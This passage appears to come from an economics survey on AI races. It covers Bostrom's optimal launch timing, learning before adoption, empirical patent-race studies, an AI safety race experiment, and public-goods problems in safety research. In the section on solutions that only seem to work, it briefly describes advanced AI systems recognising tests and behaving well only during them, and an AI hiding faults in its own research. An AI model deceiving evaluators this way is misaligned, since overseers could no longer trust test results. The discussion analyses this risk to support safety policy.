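The planner should wait while the launch risk is above this level, and launch once it falls to it. With k at 10 percent a year, the rule gives:

| Background hazard per year | Largest launch risk worth accepting | Wait if the launch risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 39 years |
| 1% | 9% | 17 years |
| 2.5% | 20% | 9 years |

The initial risk affects how long to wait but not how much risk to accept at release. If k is zero, the formula gives an acceptable risk of 100 percent, because any chance of escaping a constant background hazard is better than none.

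The answer also depends on what the decision-maker counts as a catastrophe. A government that counts defeat in war as one may face a hazard of 1 percent a year, even if the hazard of human extinction is only 0.1 percent. It would then accept a launch risk about nine times the level that would be best for humanity.

### Counting the people who die while waiting

Bostrom uses a much higher background hazard because he counts ordinary deaths. He takes a person-affecting view, considering only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, or a hazard of death of 2.5 percent a year. He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Their hazard would then fall to about 0.07 percent a year, and they could expect to live another 1,400 years.

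If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching increases their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. Bostrom therefore compares launching to risky surgery for a fatal illness and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. The 97 percent limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33 percent. If people discounted their own future at 3 percent a year, the limit would be 44 percent even with the 1,400 years. With the same discounting, it would be 72 percent if life after the launch were also twice as good.

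When waiting makes the launch safer, the planner should launch at a risk of

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k),

where m₀ is the hazard of death before the launch and m₁ the hazard afterwards. Since people would still die at the rate m₁ after a successful launch, only the difference counts against waiting. The formula gives the second column below, and the waits are Bostrom's:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Largest risk worth accepting | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
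|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If the launch risk falls by only 1 percent a year, waiting loses more lives than it saves unless the risk is extremely high. If it falls by 90 percent a year, most of the risk is gone within two years, and there is little reason to wait longer. The longest waits occur between these extremes, when progress is fast enough to make waiting worthwhile but still needs many years to remove most of the risk.

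The best launch date for a person depends on how long they expect to live. If safety progress is 10 percent a year, someone who expects to live another 10 years should accept a launch risk of 48 percent, while someone who expects to live another 60 should accept 13 percent. Bostrom concludes that ethical theories that give extra weight to the worst off would favor an earlier launch, because the old and the sick have less to lose and less time to wait.

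### Why the pause comes late

These calculations assume that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom expects progress to be fastest just after developers have built AGI and before they release it widely, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help with their work. In his examples, the launch risk falls at an annual rate of 70 percent for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, 25 percent for the next year, 5 or 10 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on.

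If AGI is five years away and the launch risk is 50 percent today, the best plan is to wait 1.3 years between building AGI and launching it. That pause cuts the launch risk by 48 percent, while the five years of work beforehand, which lower the risk by 5 percent a year, cut it by only 23 percent. If the planner could also make AGI arrive sooner, it would be best to skip the five years and still pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

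The case for a late pause depends on these rates, which are assumed, not measured, and on somebody being able to pause. Bostrom notes that a leading developer could use up its lead on extra precautions, but he thinks current leads amount to a few months at most. A longer pause would need government action or an agreement between rivals. He warns that a pause might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again. Computing hardware might also keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances in a dangerous jump when the pause ends. For such reasons, he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

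Rules that force a delay can also fail by reducing development time without postponing release. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms whose AI systems become better and safer with more development time, but the first to release gets a larger share of the market. As in Barzel's problem, the firms release too early. Qi then adds a compulsory waiting period, during which a firm may not change the system it has submitted for review. If the firms would have released after 12 months, a three-month wait makes them stop work and submit after nine. The systems still come out at 12 months, but with three months less work.

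Qi's paper is a preliminary preprint, and this result depends on freezing the system during the review. Bostrom's pause, by contrast, works because researchers keep improving the system while they wait. Qi finds that a minimum quality standard avoids the problem, since a firm then gains nothing by submitting unfinished work.

### What about future generations?

The obvious objection to Bostrom's result is that it leaves out everyone who might live in the future. A delay of a few decades would harm them very little compared with extinction. Someone who gives them the same weight as people alive today should include only threats to humanity's survival in the background hazard, not ordinary deaths.

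The best waiting time depends heavily on what the planner values. Suppose AGI is available now, the launch risk is 50 percent, and safety improves on Bostrom's schedule, with the 5 percent rate in the middle years. Bostrom's planner waits 1.3 years. A planner who cares only about humanity's survival and faces a background extinction hazard of 0.1 percent a year should wait about 78 years, by which time most people alive today would be dead.

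Bostrom doesn't dispute this point. He leaves the analysis that includes future generations to later work, and notes that he argued in 2003 that very long delays could in theory be best if they lowered existential risk. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that deciding which date is best overall would require considering other important factors. His numbers therefore describe what would be good for people alive today, and anyone who also cares about later generations can't rely on them alone to decide when to launch.

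He does argue that the world without superintelligence is dangerous too, and that other technologies will probably make it more dangerous. In the example, raising the background extinction hazard from 0.1 to 1 percent a year would cut the wait from 78 years to 6.3. So people who agree that future generations matter most could still disagree about the date by decades if they disagree about how dangerous the world would be without superintelligence.

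### When does waiting teach anything?

So far the planner has known how dangerous a launch would be. If the danger is unknown, waiting may also be worthwhile because it gives people time to find out. How much they learn depends on where the evidence comes from.

Suppose a new technology would bring a gain of 10 a year if it is safe and a loss of 20 a year if it is dangerous. There is a 30 percent chance that it is dangerous, the discount rate is 5 percent, and nobody can withdraw the technology once it is in use. On average it gains 1 a year, so it seems worth adopting. But within a year, people could learn whether it is safe, either simply because time passes or only by using it on at least a tenth of the full scale:

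| Plan for the first year | Value if time reveals the danger | Value if only use reveals the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Full use at once | 20 | 20 |
| No use | 133 | 19 |
| Use at a tenth of full scale | 122 | 122 |

A year's delay is the best plan if the danger becomes clear with time, but it achieves nothing if the danger becomes clear only through use, in which case a small trial is best. A trial that people could undo would be worth 133 in both cases. If they could undo even full use after a year, using the technology everywhere at once would be best, at 134.

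Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study the case where society learns about the risks over time. They find that adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and then speeding up. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Firms that don't bear all of the damage won't choose the best pace. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, which covered the 2023 version, the best policy may combine a tax on machine learning with limits on its use in particular industries.

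In contrast, Gans (2025) argues in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* that when regulators learn about harms from real use, society should generally adopt AI faster, because it then gets the benefits and finds the problems sooner. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the paper, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to judge in a laboratory.

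His argument is convincing for harms that people can notice and correct, but it gives no reason to hurry if the first clear evidence of danger might be a catastrophe that nobody survives. For such dangers, useful evidence has to come from tests before release or from weaker systems that can do only limited damage.

In another version of his model, Bostrom adds tests of this kind. The planner begins with no idea which of seven levels of launch risk, from 1 to 99 percent, is correct. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, so waiting provides information only because they keep working. The chance of failing a test equals the current launch risk. By the first test, the researchers' work has lowered the planner's average estimate of the risk from 50 to 40 percent. Failing the test raises that estimate to 64 percent, and passing lowers it to 24 percent.

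The planner should then decide after each test instead of fixing a launch date in advance. If AGI is available now and safety improves by 5 percent a year in the middle period, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years. If safety improves by 10 percent a year in that period, testing shortens it from 6.3 to 4.2 years. In that case the average risk at launch rises from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, but the planner still does better overall because safe systems come into use sooner.

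### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning from time and learning from use. In its model, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale it back down. The technology is either good or bad for society. The firm gains more from a good technology, or suffers less from a bad one, than society does, so it is willing to take more risk. It may also know more than the regulator, who can't tell how much more.

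They recommend an adaptive speed limit. For each period, the regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology if it were in control, and sets that as the firm's upper limit. The regulator adjusts the limit as new evidence arrives, and the firm may choose any scale up to it. In the earlier example, the first year's limit would be zero if the danger becomes apparent with time, and one tenth of full scale if it becomes apparent only through use.

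This policy gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm knows and however much risk it wants to take. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, the regulator can't do better than follow its own plan. If the firm knows more, it may stop short of the limit because it has seen signs of danger. A firm that likes risk more than society does will slow down only when society would also benefit from slowing down. A firm that ignored the danger completely would go as fast as the limit allows, which is the regulator's own plan.

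Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among policies with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator will never have a reason to abandon. A similar result holds if delay also gives people time to make the technology safer, for example through safety research or new laws.

Their model has one firm and a regulator who can enforce the limit, so it leaves out foreign rivals and secret development. They leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. The limit depends on how much the regulator expects to learn from time and how much from use, and these can have opposite effects on it. Looking back, they think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems hadn't caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from building them. But a good outcome doesn't prove that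 the risk was low beforehand, and a regulator has to set the limit before knowing the outcome.

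## Do real competitors behave as race models say?

Advice on how to slow a race depends on how competitors respond to one another. Race models predict those responses by assuming that everyone calculates correctly. Economists have checked the predictions against the behavior of drug companies, disk-drive makers and volunteers playing for small sums of money.

Whether competitors react to each other doesn't show whether they are racing. In Lee and Wilde's model, two firms race and work faster than a single owner would, but each keeps the same effort throughout. Laboratories reacted to each other without racing when they gave up on cold fusion after others had failed.

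### Drug companies that barely react

In *Racing To Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson (1994) looked for reactions between rivals in the drug industry, which people often cited as a prime example of racing. Ten large companies gave them internal data on individual research programmes over more than 17 years. The data cover the search for promising new drugs but not the later clinical work. Company totals would have been much less useful, because a firm that responds to a rival's heart disease research might take the money from its own cancer research and leave its total unchanged.

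If firms reacted strongly to their rivals, one firm's spending on a type of drug should move with its rivals' spending. Cockburn and Henderson found only a very weak correlation, and it didn't hold up once they accounted for technological opportunity. A discovery that makes a disease easier to treat can lead every company to spend more on it, even if none is reacting to the others. Changes in spending showed no correlation across firms.

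A company's spending on a programme depended heavily on its earlier spending. Cockburn and Henderson think one reason is that changing the size of a research programme is costly. Most race models leave out this cost. In Vickers's stage race, for example, a firm changes its effort as soon as a rival completes a stage.

The data also show that a company's research was more productive when its rivals' research went well, which is evidence against the idea that one firm's success leaves less for the others to find. Cockburn and Henderson interpret this as a sign that firms learn from each other's results.

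They conclude only that the most wasteful races in the theory probably describe the industry poorly. They don't conclude that drug companies ignore their rivals, because race models can produce almost any pattern of spending. Their sample consists of large companies, so it could miss how those companies and small newcomers react to each other.

### Does a rich rival make a firm work harder?

*Cash Breeds Success* (Schroth and Szalay, 2010) looks at who wins instead of who spends. It adds the need to borrow to a 1983 model by Reinganum, in which firms that already earn profits from existing products race to develop a better one. A firm that can't pay for its own research must promise an investor part of the prize, so it gains less from winning and makes less effort. Firms with more cash should therefore win more often.

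Schroth and Szalay tested this on American drug and biotechnology patents from 1975 to 1999. They treated all the patents that a company filed in the same week, and later received in the same week, as the result of one race, because companies often file related patents together. This grouped 77,704 patents into 37,283 races. They could match the winners of about 22 percent of these races to the accounts of publicly traded companies.

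Patent records identify only the winner of a race, so Schroth and Szalay assumed that each race had 14 competitors: the four companies with the most important earlier patents and the ten others most likely to win according to their model. From 1985 onwards, having more cash improved a company's chances of winning in all but the least-cited quarter of races. In the most-cited quarter in the late 1990s, a company had an average chance of 8 percent, and one standard deviation more cash would have added 4.7 percentage points.

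This is good evidence that money helps, but it doesn't show much about whether rivals respond. If 14 firms have equal hazards, each has a 7.1 percent chance of winning. If extra cash lets one firm double its hazard, its chance rises to 2/15, or 13.3 percent, and every other firm's chance falls to 6.7 percent, although none of them has changed its behaviour. Schroth and Szalay's statistical formula has a single coefficient for cash, so if cash helps its owner, the formula automatically lowers the rivals' chances and can't show whether they reacted.

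Schroth and Szalay also found that companies in the same estimated race tended to have similar research budgets, after allowing for cash, size and experience. But companies in the same field also see the same opportunities, and Cockburn and Henderson attributed most of the correlation in their own data to this. Schroth and Szalay also advise caution because they had to estimate which companies were competing.

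### Disk-drive makers that catch up

Stronger evidence that firms react to their rivals comes from the disk drive industry. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) studied the industry from 1971 to 1988, comparing the density of each firm's drives with the highest density in the industry. Firms behind the leader were more likely to improve their drives.

This fits Reinganum's 1983 model, in which a firm with a profitable product gains less by replacing it. It also resembles the race in Doraszelski's model where the follower eventually works harder than the leader. But catching up may be easier than breaking new ground, because a follower can copy. Lerner therefore controlled for technological opportunity, financing and turnover among firms. He also found that the pattern was weaker when firms made drives for their own use or when there were many newcomers. A particular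 rival's position should matter less in both cases. A firm that makes drives for its own use can copy as easily as any other, so copying alone doesn't explain the difference.

In drugs, the leaders seem to do better. Schroth and Szalay cite a study by Blundell, Griffith and Van Reenen in which leading British drug companies innovated more often. In Schroth and Szalay's own data, companies with more past patents in a field were more likely to win the next one. The rewards may explain the contrast, since a disk-drive maker profits from an improvement even if it isn't first, while a company that comes second to a drug patent may get nothing. Gan's model of AI laboratories lies between these cases, because the winner's prize is half the industry's final value.

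Close races may also be less common than the theory suggests. According to MIT Sloan, Thompson and Kuhn found that 10 percent of all patents came from races in which firms competed closely for the same invention. The share was 16 percent in computing and 5 percent in biotechnology. These figures could overstate racing, because two firms may make the same invention without knowing about each other, or understate it, because a race that the follower abandons early leaves only one invention to count.

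### Patent races in the laboratory

Researchers who run an experiment know who is competing, what the prize is and who is ahead. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, had volunteers play the stage race modelled by Harris and Vickers, who predicted that the leader would make more effort than the follower. Leaders didn't invest more than followers who were close behind them, and the gap between competitors mostly didn't affect investment as predicted. The race also didn't turn into a near-monopoly as the gap widened. Tied players did invest more near the finish, but investment generally rose with progress, so this may have had little to do with the tie. Zizzo concluded that the results gave the theory only limited support.

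Later experiments came closer to the predictions. *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) studied races with no fixed end and more than one prize. In theory, small changes in the rules should decide whether competition continues or one player becomes an entrenched leader. The volunteers' strategies changed much less than the theory predicts, and most races tended towards an entrenched leader. Investment was highest when rivals were close, but the paper found that this had little to do with a desire to beat the other player. A model of self-interested players who sometimes make mistakes could explain it.

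In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had volunteers play a race much like Fudenberg and colleagues' model, in which firms advance zero, one or two steps at a time. They added a spillover, so that if both players invested in a round, each gained an extra step. As the theory predicts, tied players invested the most on average, followed by leaders and then followers. But the volunteers wasted some effort when one player started ahead, while the theory predicts they would waste none.

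Each volunteer played ten races, and with practice their play moved closer to the theory in the second half of the session. Companies racing to build a new technology may get only one attempt, so the early rounds could be the better guide to their behaviour.

Kassab and Xie also describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo that let players cooperate on their research. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate, but they stopped as they approached the finish. If AI laboratories behave the same way, restraint early in a race is weak evidence that they will hold back near the end.

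### A race with a safe option

None of those experiments offered a choice between speed and safety. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online and matched in pairs. Each person played a company in a technology race and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in the round itself. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

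Each race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it had a 20 percent chance of ending, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth 2 pounds, and tied players split them. But a winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. In the 90 percent group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

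After the first round, people chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but found no difference. A person's willingness to gamble, which they measured beforehand, didn't predict unsafe choices either.

The rules help explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. For a race of exactly nine rounds, the expected winnings in points are:

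| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices observed | Each player, if both always choose Safe | Each player, if both always choose Unsafe | A player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who never does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

A single Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe, and it brings only a 10 percent chance of a setback, even in the group where that chance could rise to 90 percent. This tempts each player to edge ahead, but if both keep doing so, they can end up far worse off than if both had stayed safe. At the average rate of unsafe choices in the 90 percent group, a winner had about an even chance of losing everything.

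The somewhat higher rate of unsafe choices in the 10 percent group is harder to interpret. Fernández Domingos and Han added that group after seeing the earlier results. About 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The difference in unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for nationality and other personal characteristics.

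### Did falling behind make people less careful?

The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. A player otherwise equally likely to choose Safe or Unsafe had about a 70 percent chance of choosing Unsafe in the round after the rival did. This link is weaker in a second model that gives each pair its own baseline, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. But players were paired at random, so a pair's baseline may itself reflect how the two players reacted to each other earlier.

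The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. If both players had just chosen Safe, being one step behind would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57 percent. This estimate is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the model leaves out each person's first move. For people who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate is that being one step behind would lower a 50 percent chance to about 46 percent. The effect of falling behind therefore seems to depend on what a player has just done.

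Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that the patterns don't establish cause and effect. Their results are stronger evidence that people copy a rival's risky behaviour than that people have a general fear of falling behind.

A prize of 2 pounds can't reproduce the pressure on a company with billions of dollars at stake, or the fear of a disaster. The setback in the experiment could also affect only the winner, so a player could escape the danger by losing, and a reckless player couldn't hurt a careful rival. But in the AI models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Gan, one laboratory's disaster ruins every laboratory.

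It isn't clear whether a shared danger would make people more or less careful. Losing the race would no longer protect a player from a setback, which might encourage both players to slow down. But each player would bear only part of the harm from an unsafe move, and the other player could still ruin a careful one. An experiment could test this by changing one rule so that a setback wipes out both players' earnings.

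### What would restraint look like at an AI laboratory?

The drug and disk-drive companies didn't face a shared danger either, so their data can't be used to test the models' most important prediction for AI, that competitors may slow down if racing is dangerous enough for all of them. That prediction has to be tested on the AI laboratories themselves.

The White House accord of September 2026 may show that laboratories restrain themselves once they can see the danger they share, and that the accord's safety audits will help them trust each other to go slower. Or it may show that laboratories accept precautions, and may even stop work briefly after an accident, but keep racing. The accord sets no speed limit, which slightly favours the second reading. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep to a safe pace without an outside limit, as long as each would soon discover that the other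 was cheating.

A pause in training after an accident would fit both readings. The accident might convince a laboratory that the danger is greater than it had thought, in which case the laboratory should keep working more slowly well after the pause. In the Fudenberg and Koh example, a firm that estimated the yearly hazard at 5 percent would always prefer to race, but if it raised its estimate to 15 percent, it would be willing to pace if its rival did too. A laboratory that had stopped only to repair a fault should return to its old speed, or go faster to make up for lost time.

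The length of the pause matters much less. A one-month halt would lengthen Gan's 18-month takeoff by about 6 percent, while the best shared rule for his three laboratories would make it almost four times as long. A better measure is the share of computing power that a laboratory devotes to capability research in the year after a pause, compared with the year before. It would also help to know whether work resumed because the laboratory had finished its safety work or because a rival had released a stronger model.

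A rival that keeps going during the pause hasn't necessarily rejected restraint, since even Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy lets a follower catch up. The rivals' behavior is more informative once they are level and safety research is still behind. If both then hold back, including the one that had no accident, that supports the first reading, whereas the follower overtaking would support the second.

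Even a slowdown at several laboratories at once could have a common cause, such as a shortage of chips or a new law. Cockburn and Henderson could separate common causes from reactions to rivals because ten companies gave them years of data on individual programmes. The equivalent for AI would be monthly records of how much computing power each laboratory gave to each project, which auditors with inside access could collect.

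## Where does the analogy between invention and AI safety fail?

In the basic race models, a given amount of research always gives the same chance of success, and the winning firm has an invention that works and collects the reward. Economists can check their assumptions against thousands of past inventions. AI safety research differs on all these points. Some of the differences only change a model's numbers, but others reverse the recommendations drawn from it.

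### Solutions that only seem to work

An inventor can usually show that an invention works by using it. Safety is harder to show because it means certain things will never happen. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that no finite set of tests can fully establish the safety of a general-purpose AI system, because the range of situations it may face is effectively unlimited.

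If a system passes a thousand tests in a row, that is strong evidence only that it fails less than about 0.3 percent of the time. At a million tasks a day, it could still fail nearly 3,000 times a day. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use.

The two-clock model counts every solution as a success. If safety research and dangerous AI are equally likely to come first, the chance of success is 50 percent. But if 30 percent of declared solutions are false and nobody finds out in time, the chance is only 35 percent, and faster research cannot raise it above 70 percent. If researchers could spot a false solution immediately and go back to work, the chance would be 41 percent, and faster research could raise it towards 100 percent.

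Checking takes effort that could go into finding solutions. Suppose it takes a third of the researchers' effort and cuts the share of false solutions from 30 to 10 percent. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how fast safety research is compared with the deadline:

| Safety hazard before checking, compared with the deadline hazard | Chance of success without checking | Chance of success with checking |
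|---|---|---|
| Half | 23.3% | 22.5% |
| Equal | 35% | 36% |
| Four times | 56% | 65% |

Bostrom's model of repeated tests partly solves this problem, because passing a test lowers the estimated risk without proving that the system is safe. But the model assumes that the system doesn't try to fool the tests, whereas an advanced AI system might behave well only because it recognises a test. Navaie points out that an apparent pass may then be evidence of deception.

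Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each test catches 80 percent of unsafe systems and never fails a safe one. One pass raises the chance that the system is safe to 83 percent, and several independent passes bring it close to 100 percent. If half of all unsafe systems can recognise the tests and behave well during them, and each test still catches 80 percent of the other half, one pass raises the chance to only 63 percent, and no number of further passes can raise it above 67 percent.

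Outside checks could catch some of these errors, but such checks seem rare. Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is small, and Navaie assessed it alone. Even allowing for chance, though, the result suggests that fewer than about 28 percent of such papers have this kind of support.

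Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model also depends on firms knowing exactly how far safety has progressed. In the earlier example with a hazard of 15 percent a year, if both firms slightly overestimated the safety threshold, they would stay just above the true threshold indefinitely. They would believe they were safe while facing a 78 percent chance of disaster within ten years.

### Why private effort falls short

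Rivals in a patent race often spend too much because each is trying to take the prize from the others. Companies often spend too little on safety research because everyone benefits from it, whoever pays. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, explain that each company bears the full cost of its own safety work but captures only part of the benefit.

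Private firms spend too little on safety research even without a race. Suppose that spending x million dollars on it brings an industry benefits worth 20√x million dollars. A single owner of the whole industry would spend 100 million, because beyond that each extra million brings in less than a million. If ten equal firms share the benefit, each receives 2√x million, and none of them gains from adding money once total spending reaches 1 million, which is 1 percent of what would be best for them as a group.

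People outside the industry also benefit from safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties, which weakens companies' incentive to prevent them. If outsiders in the example gained as much as the industry does, the best level of spending for everyone would be 400 million, but the firms would still spend 1 million.

Markets can handle ordinary errors better, such as a chatbot giving customers bad legal advice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. Each business can train the model further on its own data, which makes its service safer and cheaper to run. Competition generally leads the businesses to do more of this training than would maximise their industry's total profit.

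An AI supplier's safety work benefits every business that uses its model. But the supplier negotiates its fees with each business and recovers only part of the added value, so it may invest too little. In Tsoy's economic model, minimum safety standards raise investment by both the supplier and the businesses, although strict ones might slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophes.

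*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also predicts too little safety research on the most advanced AI, because the research is expensive to start and much of its benefit goes to other firms. One serious accident could damage the whole industry's reputation, but no firm wants to pay alone to protect it. Legal liability would give firms more reason to be careful, but only about damage they could afford to pay for, which excludes a catastrophe that killed everyone. According to the paper, the largest technology companies could survive a claim of 20 billion dollars, while many AI startups could not.

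Gan's race model includes part of this problem, since each of its three laboratories counts only a third of the hazard it creates. But the model fixes the share of compute that goes to safety research, so it doesn't show how much safety research the laboratories would choose to fund.

### What could a prize or a patent do?

Unlike most inventions, a safeguard is worth more to its owner if competitors use it too, because an accident at a laboratory without it could harm everyone, including the owner. A patent would let the inventor charge for the safeguard, and laboratories that couldn't or wouldn't pay would have to do without it.

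A prize avoids this problem if the winner has to publish the solution. In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney argues that prizes work well when nobody can predict who will succeed and judges can easily check the result. His most promising example is hardware that verifies how data centres use their chips, because a funder can describe in technical detail what the hardware must do. He doubts that anyone could write a similar description of a solution to alignment.

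If the judges can't recognise a real solution, a prize will reward false ones too. The money may attract more researchers and speed up the work, but if 30 percent of winning solutions are false, the chance of success still can't exceed 70 percent.

Prizes also discourage teams from sharing partial results, so several teams may repeat the same work. Delaney suggests additional prizes for partial results and promising failures, on condition that the winners publish their findings.

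Researchers must also pay for their work before they know whether they will win. At a discount rate of 5 percent and a deadline hazard of 10 percent, a $10 million prize payable in ten years is worth $2.2 million today, even to a team that is sure to win it unless AI arrives first. Delaney sees an advantage in paying later, because the funder's investments can grow in the meantime. A reader replied that this helps only if the funder expects a higher return than the researchers do.

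There isn't much evidence about how well large prizes work. A literature review by the research organisation Rethink Priorities found relatively little published work on large prizes with criteria set in advance.

### When safety work brings AI closer

The two-clock model treats the progress of safety research and the arrival of AI as independent, but a method that makes an AI system more reliable may also make it more useful. Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety measures may not work until advanced capabilities exist.

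Suppose the deadline hazard is 10 percent a year without any safety research, and each unit of safety hazard adds half a unit to it. A safety hazard of 10 percent then raises the deadline hazard to 15 percent, and the chance of success is 40 percent instead of 50. More safety research still helps, but much less than it would without the spillover:

| Safety hazard per year | Chance of success without spillover | Chance of success with spillover |
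|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 40% |
| 20% | 67% | 50% |
| 40% | 80% | 57% |
| Without limit | Approaches 100% | Approaches 67% |

Some projects can lower the chance of success. Success depends on the ratio of the safety hazard to the deadline hazard, so a project helps only if it raises the safety hazard by a larger percentage. If the safety hazard is 20 percent and the deadline hazard is 10 percent, a project that adds 2 percentage points to the safety hazard and 1.5 to the deadline hazard lowers the chance of success from 66.7 to 65.7 percent. If the safety hazard were only 5 percent, the same project would raise the chance from 33 to 38 percent.

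In this model, a low deadline hazard is a reason to be strict about spillovers, because a small addition raises the hazard by a large percentage. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), which analyses a fund for alignment work, reaches the opposite conclusion, that spillovers are less dangerous if deployment is further away.

The second answer makes sense if AI has a fixed distance to cover. Suppose AI becomes dangerous after 30 more units of progress, advances by 2 units a year, and safety research needs ten years. The research then finishes in time as long as its spillovers add no more than 1 unit a year to AI progress. If only 24 units remain, the limit is 0.4 units a year. A funder therefore has to decide whether AI progress is memoryless or cumulative before judging whether distant AI is a reason to tolerate spillovers.

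The same paper suggests that the fund should support only projects whose results have a low measured correlation with general AI capability, with the limit set somewhat below the critical level to allow for errors. But this correlation is easier to measure for an existing method than to predict for a proposal.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, tests how much spillovers matter to a regulator who must choose a fixed division of compute before knowing how safety research works. In the ten cases where safety work doesn't speed up capability research, not knowing raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points. With spillovers, the increase can be 5.9 points in the main comparison.

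Spillovers make the delay from safety rules shorter than the regulator expected, and a regulator who knew this would have required more safety work. Spillovers can therefore be an argument for more safety research when a regulator limits the total delay, even though they make each unit of research less effective in the two-clock model.

### Research that AI does

AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, so the same spending no longer gives the same chance of success every year. Research productivity depends on the capability that laboratories are racing to build. In Gan's takeoff, for example, research productivity rises tenfold.

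Better AI assistance is a reason to save some safety effort for later. Suppose safety research becomes twice as productive every two years and the deadline hazard stays at 10 percent a year. Effort saved for eight years would produce 16 times as much as the same effort today and have a 45 percent chance of being in time, so its expected output would be about seven times as large.

But AI that speeds up safety research can also speed up capability research. If the deadline hazard also doubles every two years, waiting soon stops being worthwhile:

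| Years of waiting | Output if in time (today = 1) | Expected output if the hazard stays at 10% | Expected output if the hazard doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 8 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 16 | 7.2 | 0.2 |

A planner should keep waiting as long as productivity grows faster than the current deadline hazard. Here productivity grows at about 35 percent a year, and the rising hazard reaches that level after 3.6 years.

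*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives another reason why faster AI progress may leave less time for safety. If capability advances twice as fast, it argues, researchers can use each generation of AI for only half as long before a stronger one replaces it, so they make less safety progress at every level of capability.

Gan checks his assumptions against Anthropic's reports from 2026, which give some idea of how one laboratory divides its resources. The company estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of the year, and the rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Anthropic also reported that it had delayed releases so that safety measures could keep up.

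A sceptic could object that none of this shows how much AI speeds up research. The 6 percent estimate relies on rough labels from a single week, and both figures measure how much compute the company used, not how much it learned. AI's share of the work can also be misleading. Even if AI did 80 percent of a project instantly, the project would finish only five times as fast, because people would still need the same time for the other 20 percent.

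The best time for safety work also depends on which kind of research AI helps most. In Gan's baseline, AI makes capability research faster but leaves safety research as productive as before, which favours doing safety work early. He notes that this advice can change if the productivity of safety research rises quickly enough. Safety research done by AI needs careful checking, since a system that can hide its faults in a test might also hide them in its research.

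### No past catastrophes to study

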